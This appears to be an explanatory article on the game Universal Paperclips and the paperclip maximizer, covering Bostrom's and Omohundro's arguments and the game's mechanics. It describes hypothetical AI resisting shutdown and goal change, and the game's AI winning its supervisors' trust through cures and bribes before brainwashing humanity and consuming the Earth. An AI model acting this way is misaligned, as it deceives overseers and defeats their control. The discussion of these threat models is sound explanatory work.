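# Universal Paperclips and popular understanding of the paperclip maximizer

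## What are the paperclip maximizer and the incremental game?

Universal Paperclips is a free browser game that Frank Lantz, a game designer and professor of game studies, released on 9 October 2017. The player plays an AI that makes paperclips. At first the AI makes one paperclip per mouse click and sells them to buy more wire. By the end it is turning all the matter in the universe into paperclips. The screen shows little besides text, buttons and very large numbers.

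Universal Paperclips combines a thought experiment about AI with a genre of game that developed separately. The paperclip maximizer, which comes from philosophy, is an imagined superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In an incremental game, the player accumulates a number and spends it to make the number grow faster. The genre began as a parody of other games.

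### Bostrom's paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximizer in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short paper that he calls a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas. The paper mentions paperclips in two sentences, several pages apart. Both are about a superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue, the chess computer, does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. Corporations don't qualify either, because they are too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect.

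Bostrom first mentions the paperclips in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from ordinary technology. One is that an artificial intellect need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom observes that humans make unwilling slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to revolt. It could equally well have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and it would then do everything it could to resist any attempt to change that goal.

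Why would it resist? Bostrom's argument comes two sections later, and he uses it there to reassure. Suppose that your top goal is X, and that you could turn yourself into someone who wants Y instead. You judge the option by the goal you have now, and by that standard it is a bad one, because a person who wants Y will do less for X. So you leave your goal alone. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be relied on to stay friendly. But nothing in the argument depends on X being friendly. Put paperclips in the place of X and the same reasoning protects the paperclips. (He does restrict it to minds with a clearly identified top goal, which humans may not have.)

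In the paper's last section, on whether to hurry or delay the development of superintelligence, Bostrom imagines a well-meaning team of programmers making a big mistake in designing a machine's goal system. The machine turns all of the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom doesn't argue separately for this step, so the reader has to see that "as many as possible" has no stopping point and that another factory always means more paperclips. Others might be unable to prevent it, since he has already suggested that the first superintelligence might have no rival and could kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference.

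People who cite the paperclip example rarely mention two other points in the paper. Right after the example, Bostrom describes a subtler failure, a world that we would now judge desirable but that turns out to have lost something essential to human flourishing. He ends by recommending that people build superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible. In his view, this seems to carry the least overall risk, partly because superintelligence could help against other dangers.

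Even careful writers on the game have quoted or read Bostrom's original inaccurately. 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, a long essay on Universal Paperclips, joins his sentences about paperclips to one about killing or persuading all other agents, which he wrote about superintelligence in general. Schmalzer (2019), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, takes his words about resisting any change of goal to describe humanity's reaction to such a modest aim, when Bostrom was describing the machine's resistance.

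The origin of the paperclip example is less clear. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) credits Bostrom with the first description, and he names no source for it. But he was drawing on an online conversation that was already several years old. His references include a 1998 discussion of the technological singularity in *Extropy Online* and two web publications by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk. The example may well have come up in such discussions before it appeared in print, but the paper doesn't show whether it did. LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, has since renamed the idea the "squiggle maximizer", and the new label now appears even on a post about the game, Jayson_Virissimo (2019), *The Unexpected Philosophical Depths of the Clicker Game Universal Paperclips*.

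Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a similar scenario before Bostrom did. He speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. This goal is respectable and finite, since a single proof would be enough, and the AI consumes the planet only as a means to reach it. Bostrom's machine has a goal that nobody would defend, which is much of why the example is useful. *Paperclip maximizer* explains that nobody is likely to build such a machine, and that paperclips carry little of the emotional charge of curing cancer or winning a war. Readers therefore can't easily blame the disaster on an evil purpose or excuse it by a noble one.

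### Why almost any goal would do

Bostrom takes a lot for granted in his two sentences. Nine years later, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) supplied the missing theory in two claims, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The "almost" is needed because a very simple mind may not have room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

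Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine could still pursue paperclips, though most people's first objection is that it would notice they are worthless. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve whatever goal the agent has. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom grants that it may be, but says the man could still plan superbly. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a machine might be extremely good at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

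This is only a claim about what is possible. It does not imply that a machine with a bizarre goal is likely, or that engineers could easily install a goal of their choosing. Separately from the thesis, Bostrom guesses that an AI that counts grains of sand or calculates digits of pi would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) had already listed such means in *The Basic AI Drives*. He called them "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present in a sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet people with all sorts of aims do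 it because not doing it gets in the way of those aims.

Omohundro's own example, in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), is a chess-playing robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The paper then goes through the usual means to that goal one by one.

A robot whose goal is to win games has a reason to preserve itself, even if it has no fear of death. It can't win games while it is switched off, so plans that lead to shutdown score badly against its goal, and plans that include keeping hold of the power cord score better. This weakens the assurance a roboticist might give nervous visitors that the staff can always unplug the machine. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands this argument and explains it to his friends, while adults at his lectures have stood up red in the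 face to dispute it.

Now suppose that the owners tire of chess and want to reprogram the robot to play checkers. Judged by the robot's current goal, this is about as bad as the scrapyard, because a checkers robot wins no games of chess. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its goal. For software, Bostrom ranks keeping the goal above survival, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to care about any one copy as long as some copy goes on pursuing the goal. He allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its goal to become a more trustworthy partner in a bargain, or drop a part of the goal that takes up too much storage.

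Self-improvement is useful because its benefits last. If the robot finds a better way to search possible moves, it will play better in every later game. In Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference talk on the paper, he doubts that designers could just forbid self-improvement, since a robot with no access to its own code might build a second machine to do the work. Bostrom is more guarded, because extra intelligence has drawbacks and an agent has reason to want it only where it serves the goal. His counterexample is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He also lists better technology as a separate means to an agent's goals. The reason is much the same, since better technology lets the agent get more of what it values from the same materials.

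More matter, energy and computing power would let the robot think further ahead and play more games, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it takes them from. Omohundro expects it to break into other machines, copy itself and steal, much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The 2003 account of the Earth's conversion lacked this argument about resources. Bostrom extends the argument to space with the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the matter it finds. A single successful launch could eventually bring in the resources of a large part of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there. Because expansion would take so little effort, it could be worthwhile even to an agent that cares only about its home planet.

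A modest goal may limit an agent's use of resources less than one would hope. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent keeps checking if it has nothing better to do and loses nothing by checking. Minsky's machine, which has only one proof to find, fits the same pattern.

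The convergence thesis has limits. Some goals discourage acquiring resources. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, for example, mentions an AI that aims to use as few as possible. An agent that lacks the technology to exploit distant matter efficiently, or that faces rivals of similar power, may not find expansion worthwhile. The thesis also predicts which means an agent would seek but not what it would do to get them, so the agent might cooperate for years. Bostrom's machine for calculating digits of pi behaves well as long as doing so yields more digits, and turns on humanity once it expects to get more by destroying it. These arguments are about hypothetical agents, and neither author's case rests on experiments.

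### Games about a rising number

In Tuts+'s *Numbers Getting Bigger*, the game designer Alexander King defines the incremental game by three features: there is at least one number or currency, it increases at a set rate with little or no effort from the player, and the player can spend it to make it increase faster. Being able to spend the score sets the genre apart from games that merely keep score.

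Suppose a machine costs 100 cookies and bakes one cookie per second. After 100 seconds it has baked enough to buy a second machine. Two machines bake enough for a third in 50 seconds, and three bake enough for a fourth in about 33. If the price never changed, growth would be exponential, so designers usually slow it by making purchases increasingly expensive. In *Cookie Clicker*, Deterding (2019) compares the process to compound interest. When he played, factories and banks produced at least ten times as much as his clicking, and they kept producing while he slept. Incremental games are therefore also called "clicker games", because they start with clicking, and "idle games", because they later run largely on their own.

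The joke behind the genre was first about online role-playing games such as EverQuest, in which players killed rats to gain a level, then slimes, and each level took longer than the last. In 2002 Eric Fredricksen released Progress Quest, in which the player only creates a character. The program then does all the fighting, looting and levelling while progress bars fill. People liked it anyway, and 50 Years of Text Games describes fans who traded tips about the best starting character and kept the game open in a background window all day.

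The next target was Facebook games such as FarmVille (2009), in which players planted crops, sold them and bought more land to plant. At its height, 80 million people played it. In 2010 the games scholar Ian Bogost responded with Cow Clicker, a satire in which the player gets a cow and may click it once every six hours. More than 50,000 people played it, many of them in earnest. Historians of the genre always include Cow Clicker, but it is better called an ancestor because it doesn't really meet King's definition. As Deterding notes, players could spend their clicks on premium cows, but these earned no more clicks than ordinary ones, so the click count never grew faster.

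Tuts+'s *Numbers Getting Even Bigger* dates the genre's boom from 2013. Candy Box! opens with only a count of candies, which rises by one each second, and gradually reveals an adventure. In Cookie Clicker, by the French artist Julien Thiennot, players click a large cookie to buy cursors that click automatically, and later grandmothers, factories and spaceships, until the totals reach numbers that few players can name. Deterding had spent 8,432 hours on it, including time when the game ran unattended, and was baking more than 62 sextillion cookies per second. New purchases stay hidden until the player gets near them, and some are sinister. Later in the game, a research facility leads to the "Grandmapocalypse", in which the grandmothers fuse into a single fleshy organism.

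Kittens Game came soon after, as part of the same wave. 50 Years of Text Games describes the formula these games settled on, in which new currencies, systems or rules arrive at key milestones, giving the player something new to plan for and making the rising numbers seem to achieve something. Critics kept playing the games even though they called them mindless. *Guest Speaker* (2024), a University of Utah announcement for a talk by King, describes a genre that had gone from "absurdist arthouse critiques" to a mainstream commercial powerhouse.

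Lantz had followed this from early on. When he first saw Cow Clicker, he told Bogost how to make it more fun, and Bostrom's machine later gave him a theme for a clicker of his own. He saw that both are about making one number rise. In an interview quoted in 50 Years of Text Games, he said that a player of such a game is an intelligent being doggedly pursuing an arbitrary goal, with no outside reason to pursue it "except that it's fun to make this number go up". The likeness isn't perfect, because Bostrom's maximizer pursues paperclips in the world, while the player of a clicker game has only a counter to raise. Omohundro's chess robot illustrates the difference. If its designers tell it to maximize the register in which it counts its wins, Omohundro warns, it can stop playing chess and simply increase the register.

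## How does the player's AI go from selling paperclips to controlling the Earth?

The counter in Universal Paperclips starts at zero, above a button labeled "Make Paperclip". Each click adds one to the count and uses an inch of wire. White text on black at the top of the screen welcomes the player to the game, and nothing yet indicates that the player is an AI.

Schmalzer compares this screen with Lemonade Stand (1979), a computer game about running a child's lemonade stand, which has a similar readout of numbers. But Lemonade Stand opens with "Hi!" and tells players that they run a stand in Lemonsville, California, while Universal Paperclips doesn't tell them where they are or what their job is. Its welcome message follows a ">", the symbol the DOS operating system used to prompt users for a command. Schmalzer thinks the game casts the player as the computer, and if so, the ">" is the first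 clue.

### Wire, price and demand

At first the player runs a small business. It starts with 1,000 inches of wire, and the player has to sell enough clips to buy another spool before the wire runs out. 50 Years of Text Games reproduces a screen from early in a game, when the player has made 37 clips and sold 8 of them at $0.25 each, for $2.00 in funds. Each clip uses an inch of wire, so 963 inches remain. The next spool costs $16, so the wire for a clip that sells for 25 cents costs 1.6 cents.

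The player can raise or lower the price, and a figure for "Public Demand" moves the other way. On the same screen, demand is 32% at $0.25. The simplest rule that fits is:

demand (in percent) = 8 ÷ price (in dollars)

Here 8 ÷ 0.25 = 32. By this rule, demand would be 80% at $0.10 and 16% at $0.50. Both figures are inferences from one screen, and many other formulas would fit it too. The rule might also hold only until the player buys marketing, which raises demand at every price.

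If the rule is right and sales are proportional to demand, price times demand always equals 8, so cheap and expensive clips bring in money at the same rate as long as there are clips to sell. The price only changes how fast the stock sells. A player with a growing pile of unsold clips should lower the price, because those clips are earning nothing. If clips sell as soon as they are made, the player should raise the price, because they would sell anyway.

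Machines soon replace clicking. The first AutoClipper costs $5 and makes one clip per second, and each further one costs more. The first level of marketing costs $100, and the price doubles with each level. The player now divides income between making more clips, increasing demand and buying wire, so the game could still be about any small manufacturer.

### Trust, memory and operations

At 2,000 clips, a computing panel appears with the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification enabled." This means the AI may now expand itself, but only as far as people trust it to.

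Trust limits how many processors and units of memory the AI can have. The player begins with 2 Trust, already allocated to one processor and one unit of memory. Processors produce operations, which the player uses to complete research projects, and more processors produce them faster. Memory sets how many operations the AI can hold, at 1,000 per unit. A project that requires 2,500 operations therefore needs at least three units of memory, however long the player is willing to wait.

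Making paperclips earns the AI Trust, which lets it add processors and memory. It uses these to build up operations for projects, many of which lead to more paperclips. Lifehacker advises players to put memory ahead of processors. An AI with too little memory can't hold enough operations for the larger projects, while a slow one only takes longer to reach them.

Trust limits how much hardware the player can buy, without being used up by the purchases. According to the player-written Universal Paperclips Wiki, processors and memory combined can't normally exceed total Trust. A few projects do reduce Trust, in which case the player keeps existing hardware but can't add more until Trust rises above the combined total. For example, a player with no wire and no money has to beg for more wire through a project that takes away 1 Trust, according to the fan-written site TV Tropes.

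The player earns more Trust by making paperclips. The milestones follow the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, with a point at 3,000 clips and then at 5,000, 8,000 and 13,000. One player's notes, also titled *Universal Paperclips*, record a best time of 9 minutes 37 seconds for the first 10,000 clips, so a quick player has 5 Trust within ten minutes.

The milestones then get further apart. Each is about 1.62 times the last, so every five more points of Trust take about eleven times as many clips. The player reaches 10 Trust at 89,000 clips, 20 at about 11 million and 30 at about 1.3 billion. If these milestones were the only source of Trust, reaching 100 would take about 573 sextillion clips (573 followed by 21 zeros). At a million clips per second, that is about 18 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. An AI that only did its job well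 would never gain that much trust, so the player has to find other ways to win it.

The early projects mostly improve the factory. According to the cost table on the Universal Paperclips Wiki, four of them, which take 14,250 operations in total, raise an AutoClipper's output by 25%, 50%, 75% and 500% of the original rate, from one clip per second to 7.5. Another series gets more wire out of each spool. If each improvement multiplies the last, as the descriptions suggest, the first four turn 1,000 inches into 15,750. The WireBuyer, which takes 7,000 operations, orders new spools automatically. After the 75th AutoClipper, the player can research the MegaClipper, which starts at $500 and does the work of about 500 basic AutoClippers, leaving little reason to make clips by hand.

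### Creativity, stocks and yomi

When memory is full, the processors can't add more operations. A project called Creativity, which takes 1,000 operations, makes use of this idle time. Once it is complete, the AI accumulates creativity, a second currency, whenever its operations are at their maximum.

How fast creativity grows depends on the number of processors, *p*. The code that 50 Years of Text Games reprints sets the speed as:

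creativity speed = log₁₀(*p*) × *p*^1.1 + *p* − 1

This rate is zero with one processor and about 8.1 with 5, 21.6 with 10 and 54.1 with 20, so going from 10 to 20 makes creativity grow two and a half times as fast. This complicates the advice to favour memory. A larger memory allows projects that require more operations, but it takes longer to fill, and creativity grows only when it is full.

Creativity first unlocks odd, harmless-looking projects. The AI uses 10 creativity to write a limerick, which begins "There was an AI made of dust" and earns 1 Trust. Some projects are named after real mathematical problems, such as the Tóth sausage conjecture, about the tightest way to pack spheres. Others need both creativity and operations. The Catchy Jingle takes 45 creativity and 4,500 operations and doubles the effect of marketing.

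Spending 10,000 operations on Algorithmic Trading opens an investment engine. The player deposits money from the paperclip business, chooses low, medium or high risk, and can withdraw the cash later. The player can't control how the stocks move, but can upgrade the engine so that it gains more often than it loses. The first upgrade takes 100 yomi.

Yomi is a Japanese word for reading, which gamers use to mean reading an opponent's mind. In the game it is a currency that the AI earns from simulated contests. Strategic Modeling, which takes 12,000 operations, adds a panel with a small grid. Two strategies play each other repeatedly, each choosing Move A or Move B, and the grid shows both sides' payoffs for every combination. The player uses the grid to pick a strategy, then runs the tournament and earns more yomi the better that strategy does. The player starts with only RANDOM and can unlock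 seven other strategies, including GREEDY, MINIMAX and TIT FOR TAT, which is well known in game theory and copies its opponent's last move.

Buying every tournament strategy may not be worthwhile. In *Ideas for Global Paperclips*, the player keybounce (2017) calculated that a tournament uses 1,000 operations with one strategy but 64,000 with eight, because every strategy plays every strategy, itself included, and each pairing uses 1,000 operations. Keybounce estimated that the average return might rise only from about 100 yomi to about 140. These figures come from one player's experience, written up eleven days after the game's release, and Lantz may have changed the balance since. An AutoTourney button runs the tournaments without further attention from the player.

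Quantum computing can briefly raise operations above the limit set by memory. It requires five processors and 10,000 operations, and it does nothing until the player also buys a photonic chip. Pressing "Compute" then adds operations at some moments and subtracts them at others, so the player has to time each click. The surplus drains away within seconds, but this can be long enough to buy a project that needs more operations than memory allows. Keybounce complained that the results depended heavily on the player's computer, because the game set no limit on how fast anyone could click.

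A player who keeps clicking at the wrong moments can drive operations below zero. At −10,000, a project called Quantum Temporal Reversion becomes available, which restarts the game.

### How the AI wins trust

Lantz told PC Games Insider that the basic shape of the game was clear to him from the start, including a "relationship to your human keepers". In the later part of the first stage the AI works on this relationship by solving humanity's problems. The largest rewards, and one of the smallest, are in the wiki's cost table:

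| Project | Operations | Other costs | Trust gained | Operations per point of Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male Pattern Baldness | 20,000 | none | 20 | 1,000 |
| Cure for Cancer | 25,000 | none | 10 | 2,500 |
| World Peace | 30,000 | 15,000 yomi | 12 | 2,500 |
| Global Warming | 50,000 | 4,000 yomi | 15 | about 3,300 |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | 20,000 | 3,000 yomi, 500 creativity | 1 | 20,000 |

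As a joke, the game makes a cure for baldness (second row) take fewer operations than a cure for cancer (first row) and earn twice as much Trust. Trust measures how pleased people are with the AI, which has little to do with how much good it has done them. An AI seeking Trust has no reason to care about the difference, so it would sensibly cure baldness first.

The game describes World Peace as "Pareto optimal solutions to all global conflicts". An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. An outcome in which one side has everything can qualify, so the description is weaker than it sounds. The two cures need only computation, while peace and the climate also need yomi, the currency for predicting what others will do. This makes some sense, since peace and the climate require many parties to agree. By keybounce's figures, earning the yomi for world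 peace would take more than a hundred tournaments.

The last row refers to an idea from Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent extrapolated volition*, which proposed a way for a superintelligence to work out what to do for humanity. Volition here means what people want. Because people are often ignorant or hasty, the AI would extrapolate, predicting what they would choose if they knew more, thought faster, had the characters they wished they had and, in a phrase quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent extrapolated volition*, "had grown up farther together". The predicted wishes might still conflict, so the AI would act only on the coherent part, meaning the wishes that most people would share after these changes. In LessWrong's example, nearly everyone might want not to become paperclips, though they might never agree on the best pizza topping.

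The Coherent Extrapolated Volition project is named after one of the most ambitious proposals in the field, but completing it gives the player's AI only one point of Trust, and the AI goes on making paperclips. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's idea if the project means only that the AI has worked out humanity's extrapolated wishes, since only a machine built to follow them would stop. The player's AI may know that people don't want to become paperclips, but nothing in its goal makes that a reason to stop. The orthogonality thesis allows for such a mind. Of all the projects in the table, this one also gives the least Trust for the resources it uses, so a player who thinks only of Trust will probably leave it until late.

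Projects supply 66 Trust by the wiki's count, which isn't quite enough, but the player can buy the rest with gifts of money to the AI's human supervisors. The game calls these gifts tokens of goodwill, and TV Tropes' contributors call them bribes. The first costs $500,000 and brings 1 Trust, and each later gift costs twice as much as the one before.

The player needs 100 Trust. Projects leave the player 34 points short, or 35 counting one point the player has to spend along the way. Milestones alone would supply those 35 points at 14.9 billion clips. At 121 million clips, the player has 25 of them and still needs ten, which is about where players find themselves according to TV Tropes. The player can get the last ten by making about 123 times as many paperclips or by buying ten gifts, which cost $511.5 million in total, half of it for the last one. By this time the player may have made hundreds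 of millions of dollars on the stock market, so the gifts are usually quicker.

### The release of the HypnoDrones

The AI's takeover grows out of its marketing department. After the jingle comes Hypno Harmonics, which uses "neuro-resonant frequencies to influence consumer behavior" and makes marketing five times as effective. It costs 7,500 operations and the 1 Trust mentioned above, and TV Tropes' contributors put the Trust down to its questionable ethics. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI*, the reviewer bought it and saw public demand reach 886%. (A demand figure above 100% can't be a share of the public, and the game never explains what it is a percentage of.)

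The HypnoDrones come next, and the game describes them as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". The phrase sounds like one more advertising campaign, and a player who has been buying every upgrade may well buy this one without thinking about it. 50 Years of Text Games observes that by this stage the AI has crushed its competitors, holds a global monopoly on paperclips, and makes millions of them per second. Critics who take the game to be about capitalism draw much of their material from this stage.

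The HypnoDrones require 70,000 operations, and some players get stuck here because they have too little memory. The AI needs 70 units of memory to hold that many operations. With 100 Trust, that leaves room for 30 processors, so a player who has bought 35 can hold only 65,000 operations. Projects can't raise Trust above 100, so the player usually has to earn more by reaching further paperclip milestones, which are far apart by this point. Another project lets the player reallocate all the processors and memory, but it uses up 100,000 creativity. If the AI is only slightly short of operations, a well-timed burst of quantum computing may make up the difference.

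Releasing the drones is a separate project from building them, and it appears to require 100 Trust. The wiki treats 100 as the target for the stage, and its warning against adding more than 30 processors makes sense only if the release requires that much. The release therefore uses up all the Trust the player has earned through the limerick, the cures and the gifts. The AI gives it up because Trust was only a means to more paperclips, whereas an AI that had gathered Trust for its own sake would never do this. Bostrom's machine for calculating digits of pi would turn on people for the same kind of reason.

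The project promises "a new era of trust". When the player clicks it, the words "Release the HypnoDrones" fill the screen in enormous letters while the display shakes and flickers. *Play as an AI who makes paperclips* (2017), a MetaFilter discussion post from the day after the game's release, warned readers sensitive to flashing images about this moment. When the effect ends, Money and Trust no longer matter, the business disappears from the screen, and the AI can use the whole planet.

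The player sees no battle or resistance. TV Tropes explains that the drones brainwash everyone on Earth and that people suspected nothing after all the AI had done for them. This is a reasonable reading of the drones' name and the sequence of projects, but the player has to infer it because the game never shows the people affected.

Throughout the first stage, the game represents people only as a few quantities and lines of text. Customers appear as a percentage, and the supervisors' confidence appears as a whole number that rises by 10 when the AI cures cancer. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer, after pushing demand to a record high, could only guess at the effect on the world, writing, "I am just a computer." The reviewer suggested that society might be collapsing under a mania for paperclips, or that the AI might be keeping people just alive enough to go on buying.

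The stage works largely because the player sees only the AI's instruments, which measure what matters to making paperclips. By those measures, releasing the HypnoDrones looks like the best purchase so far. A player who could see the streets would have a reason to hesitate. A real AI might perceive the world differently.

The code records the change just as briefly. In the lines that 50 Years of Text Games reprints, a variable named `humanFlag` helps determine what the player trades for processors, and its value is 0 after the takeover. In *Universal Paperclips Bot*, a program that plays the game automatically, the player metanomial gave the heading "Free-will era" to the part that runs while this flag is on.

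*Universal Paperclips* has no panel showing the human population in this stage or any later one. After the release, the game adds a line for "Available Matter", measured in grams, which presumably includes people.

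## How does the game reach the end of the universe?

After the AI releases the HypnoDrones, paperclips replace money. The AI builds its machines out of them through a project named Tóth Tubule Enfolding, a "technique for assembling clip-making technology directly out of paperclips". The AI starts the second stage with every clip it has ever made, including the ones it sold, according to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, but the game doesn't explain how it got those back.

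### Turning the Earth into clips

In the second stage, harvester drones collect matter, wire drones turn it into wire, and factories turn the wire into clips. Solar farms supply the electricity. "Available Matter" starts at 6.00 octillion grams (6 × 10²⁷), the mass of the Earth.

50 Years of Text Games reproduces a screen from this stage on which the player has 2,296 harvester drones, 1,060 wire drones and 18 factories. Each drone uses 1 megawatt and each factory 200, for a total of 6,956. The player's 179 solar farms produce 50 megawatts each, or 8,950, which is more than enough. The harvesters collect 4.8 quadrillion grams of matter per second, but the wire drones and the factories each process only about 1.3 quadrillion, so matter piles up unused. Another factory would help, but it costs 22.0 quadrillion clips and the player has 16.8 quadrillion. The existing factories will make the difference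 in four seconds.

Mistakes are easy to undo in this stage, because a "Disassemble All" button returns all the clips spent on any type of machine. A player who has collected enough matter can turn all the harvesters back into clips, use the clips to build factories, and rebuild the harvesters later.

The same screen shows the machines running at 757% of their normal performance. This bonus comes from a project named Momentum, which keeps speeding up drones and factories while they have full power. In notes titled *Universal Paperclips*, one player warns against ever running short of energy, since that cancels the bonus.

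Even at this speed, the harvesters would need about 39,000 years to collect the rest of the Earth. At 5,000 drones, the player can buy an upgrade that makes every drone 1,000 times as effective, which would cut the time to 39 years. Two more projects, available at 50 factories and 50,000 drones, make each new machine raise the output of all the others. According to the wiki, the 6 octillion grams start to fall noticeably only after these upgrades, and the planet is gone soon afterwards.

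### Gifts from the swarm

People no longer decide how much hardware the AI may have, so it needs a new source of processors and memory. Once there are 200 drones, the player can spend 36,000 yomi on Swarm Computing, which lets the drones compute as well as work. The swarm then periodically produces "gifts", each of which the player can exchange for one processor or one unit of memory. A slider sets how much of the drones' effort goes into computing instead of gathering matter and making wire.

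The Universal Paperclips Wiki takes the rules for gifts from the game's script. For *n* drones that spend a share *s* of their effort on thinking:

gifts per delivery = 2 × log₁₀(*n*) × *s*

seconds between deliveries = 1,250 ÷ (2 × ln(*n*) × *s*)

The game rounds the number of gifts, and ln is the natural logarithm. With the slider all the way to "Think", 1,000 drones deliver 6 gifts every 90 seconds and a million drones deliver 12 every 45 seconds, so a thousand times as many drones give the player only four times as much computing power. Moving the slider makes more difference because *s* appears in both rules. If the million drones spend half their effort on thinking, they deliver 6 gifts every 90 seconds, the same as 1,000 drones with the slider all the way to "Think".

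A single drone, whose status the game gives as "Lonely", delivers nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and the script would have to divide by it. A larger swarm becomes disorganized when one type of drone outnumbers the other by more than 1.5 to 1. The player on the screen above, with more than two harvesters for every wire drone, was heading toward this. A swarm also gets bored if it is thinking when the matter runs out. Each of these two problems arises only if the player has enough yomi or creativity to fix it. Synchronizing a disorganized swarm takes 5,000 yomi, and entertaining a bored one takes 10,000 creativity the first time and 10,000 more on each later occasion.

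To leave the Earth, the player needs 120,000 operations, 5 octillion clips and 10 million megawatt-seconds of stored energy. The surplus power on the earlier screen would take about 84 minutes to fill the batteries. The clips required amount to about five sixths of the planet, so the player usually has to take most of the machines apart to get enough. A player with a million creativity to spare can also continue the limerick from the first stage with the words "If is follows ought, it'll do what they thought", though hardly anything is left of the people it refers to by then.

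### Probes that copy themselves

In the third stage, the AI sends out von Neumann probes, each of which requires 100 quadrillion clips. By the time of the second-stage screen, the AI had made 97.7 quadrillion clips in total, too few for one probe. The player launches the first probes by hand, and the probes then build copies of themselves.

The player designs the probes by dividing a limited amount of Trust among eight traits. Speed and Exploration determine how fast the probes reach new matter. Self-Replication sets how fast they multiply, and Hazard Remediation protects them from what the game describes as "dust, junk, radiation, and general entropic decay". Three more traits set how often the probes build factories, harvester drones and wire drones. The eighth, Combat, becomes available only once the probes have an enemy.

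A design that spreads the points evenly tends to fail at the start. If hazards destroy probes faster than the probes copy themselves, the fleet dies out however many the player launches. The wiki recommends starting with at least 10 points of Trust, 6 of them in Hazard Remediation and 4 in Self-Replication, and leaving exploration until the fleet can sustain itself. When that time comes, the points for Speed and Exploration should be split about equally, since the rate of finding matter depends on the two multiplied together. Six points divided 3 and 3 give 9, while 5 and 1 give only 5. (The war described below is a reason to favour Speed.)

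Increasing the probes' Trust uses yomi, so the strategy tournaments from the first stage matter again. According to the wiki, yomi is the main limit on the player's progress once the fleet is growing steadily. The AI now decides how far to trust its probes, as people decided how far to trust the AI in the first stage.

### Value drift

LessWrong's *Value drift* defines the term as a change over time, often unintended, in the goals of a person or an AI system. In the game, it means that some of the probes stop caring about paperclips, so the AI now has a misalignment problem of its own. Each time the player gives the probes more Trust, the game logs a warning that the risk of value drift has increased.

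A second screen from 50 Years of Text Games gives an idea of the size of the problem. The player has launched 2,385 probes, and these have had 77.6 octillion descendants:

| What became of the probes | Number | Share of descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed by hazards | 8.8 octillion | 11.3% |
| Lost to value drift | 5.9 octillion | 7.6% |
| Destroyed in combat | 1.16 octillion | 1.5% |
| Still working for the AI | 61.7 octillion | 79.5% |

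This fleet has lost about one probe to drift for every 13 it has built. Hazards have destroyed more, but the probes that drift become enemies.

Whether more Trust is worth the added drift depends on how the player uses it. Suppose a fleet builds 1,000 probes per minute and loses 76 to drift, the same 7.6% as on the screen. The player then buys more Trust, which raises the rate of drift by, say, half. If the new points all go into Exploration, the fleet still builds 1,000 probes per minute but now loses 114, or 11.4%. If they go into Self-Replication and raise that by half as well, the fleet builds 1,500 and loses 114, which is again 7.6%, and the AI gains 1,386 loyal probes per minute instead of 924. The increase of one half is only an illustration, but the comparison holds for any increase. Trust put into copying can make up for the drift it causes, at least in numbers, while Trust put into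 Exploration is worthwhile only if the exploring justifies the extra enemies.

The player can't avoid creating Drifters by giving the probes very little Trust, because a fleet with too few Trust points can't survive the hazards. According to an essay in Vice, the number of Drifters has "an inescapable mathematical relationship to your own expansion".

### The war against the Drifters

The Drifters do nothing until shortly after their number passes a million, when they begin to destroy the AI's probes. The probes have no defence until the player buys the Combat project for 150,000 operations. A small display, which the game designer Bennett Foddy made for Lantz, shows the two sides as swarms of dots that swirl and collide.

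The Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Combat* explains that the game's counts of living and killed Drifters always add up to the number of probes lost to value drift. So the Drifters don't multiply. Each began as one of the AI's own probes, and their numbers grow only because the AI's probes multiply.

The same page quotes the code for a collision. Let *P* be the number of probes in it, *D* the number of Drifters, *C* the points in Combat, and *r* a random number between 0 and 1 that the game draws afresh for each roll. With the common factor of one half cancelled, a Drifter dies if

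*C* × (0.1 + 0.15*r*) × *P*/*D* > 1

and a probe dies if

1.75*r* × *D*/*P* > 1

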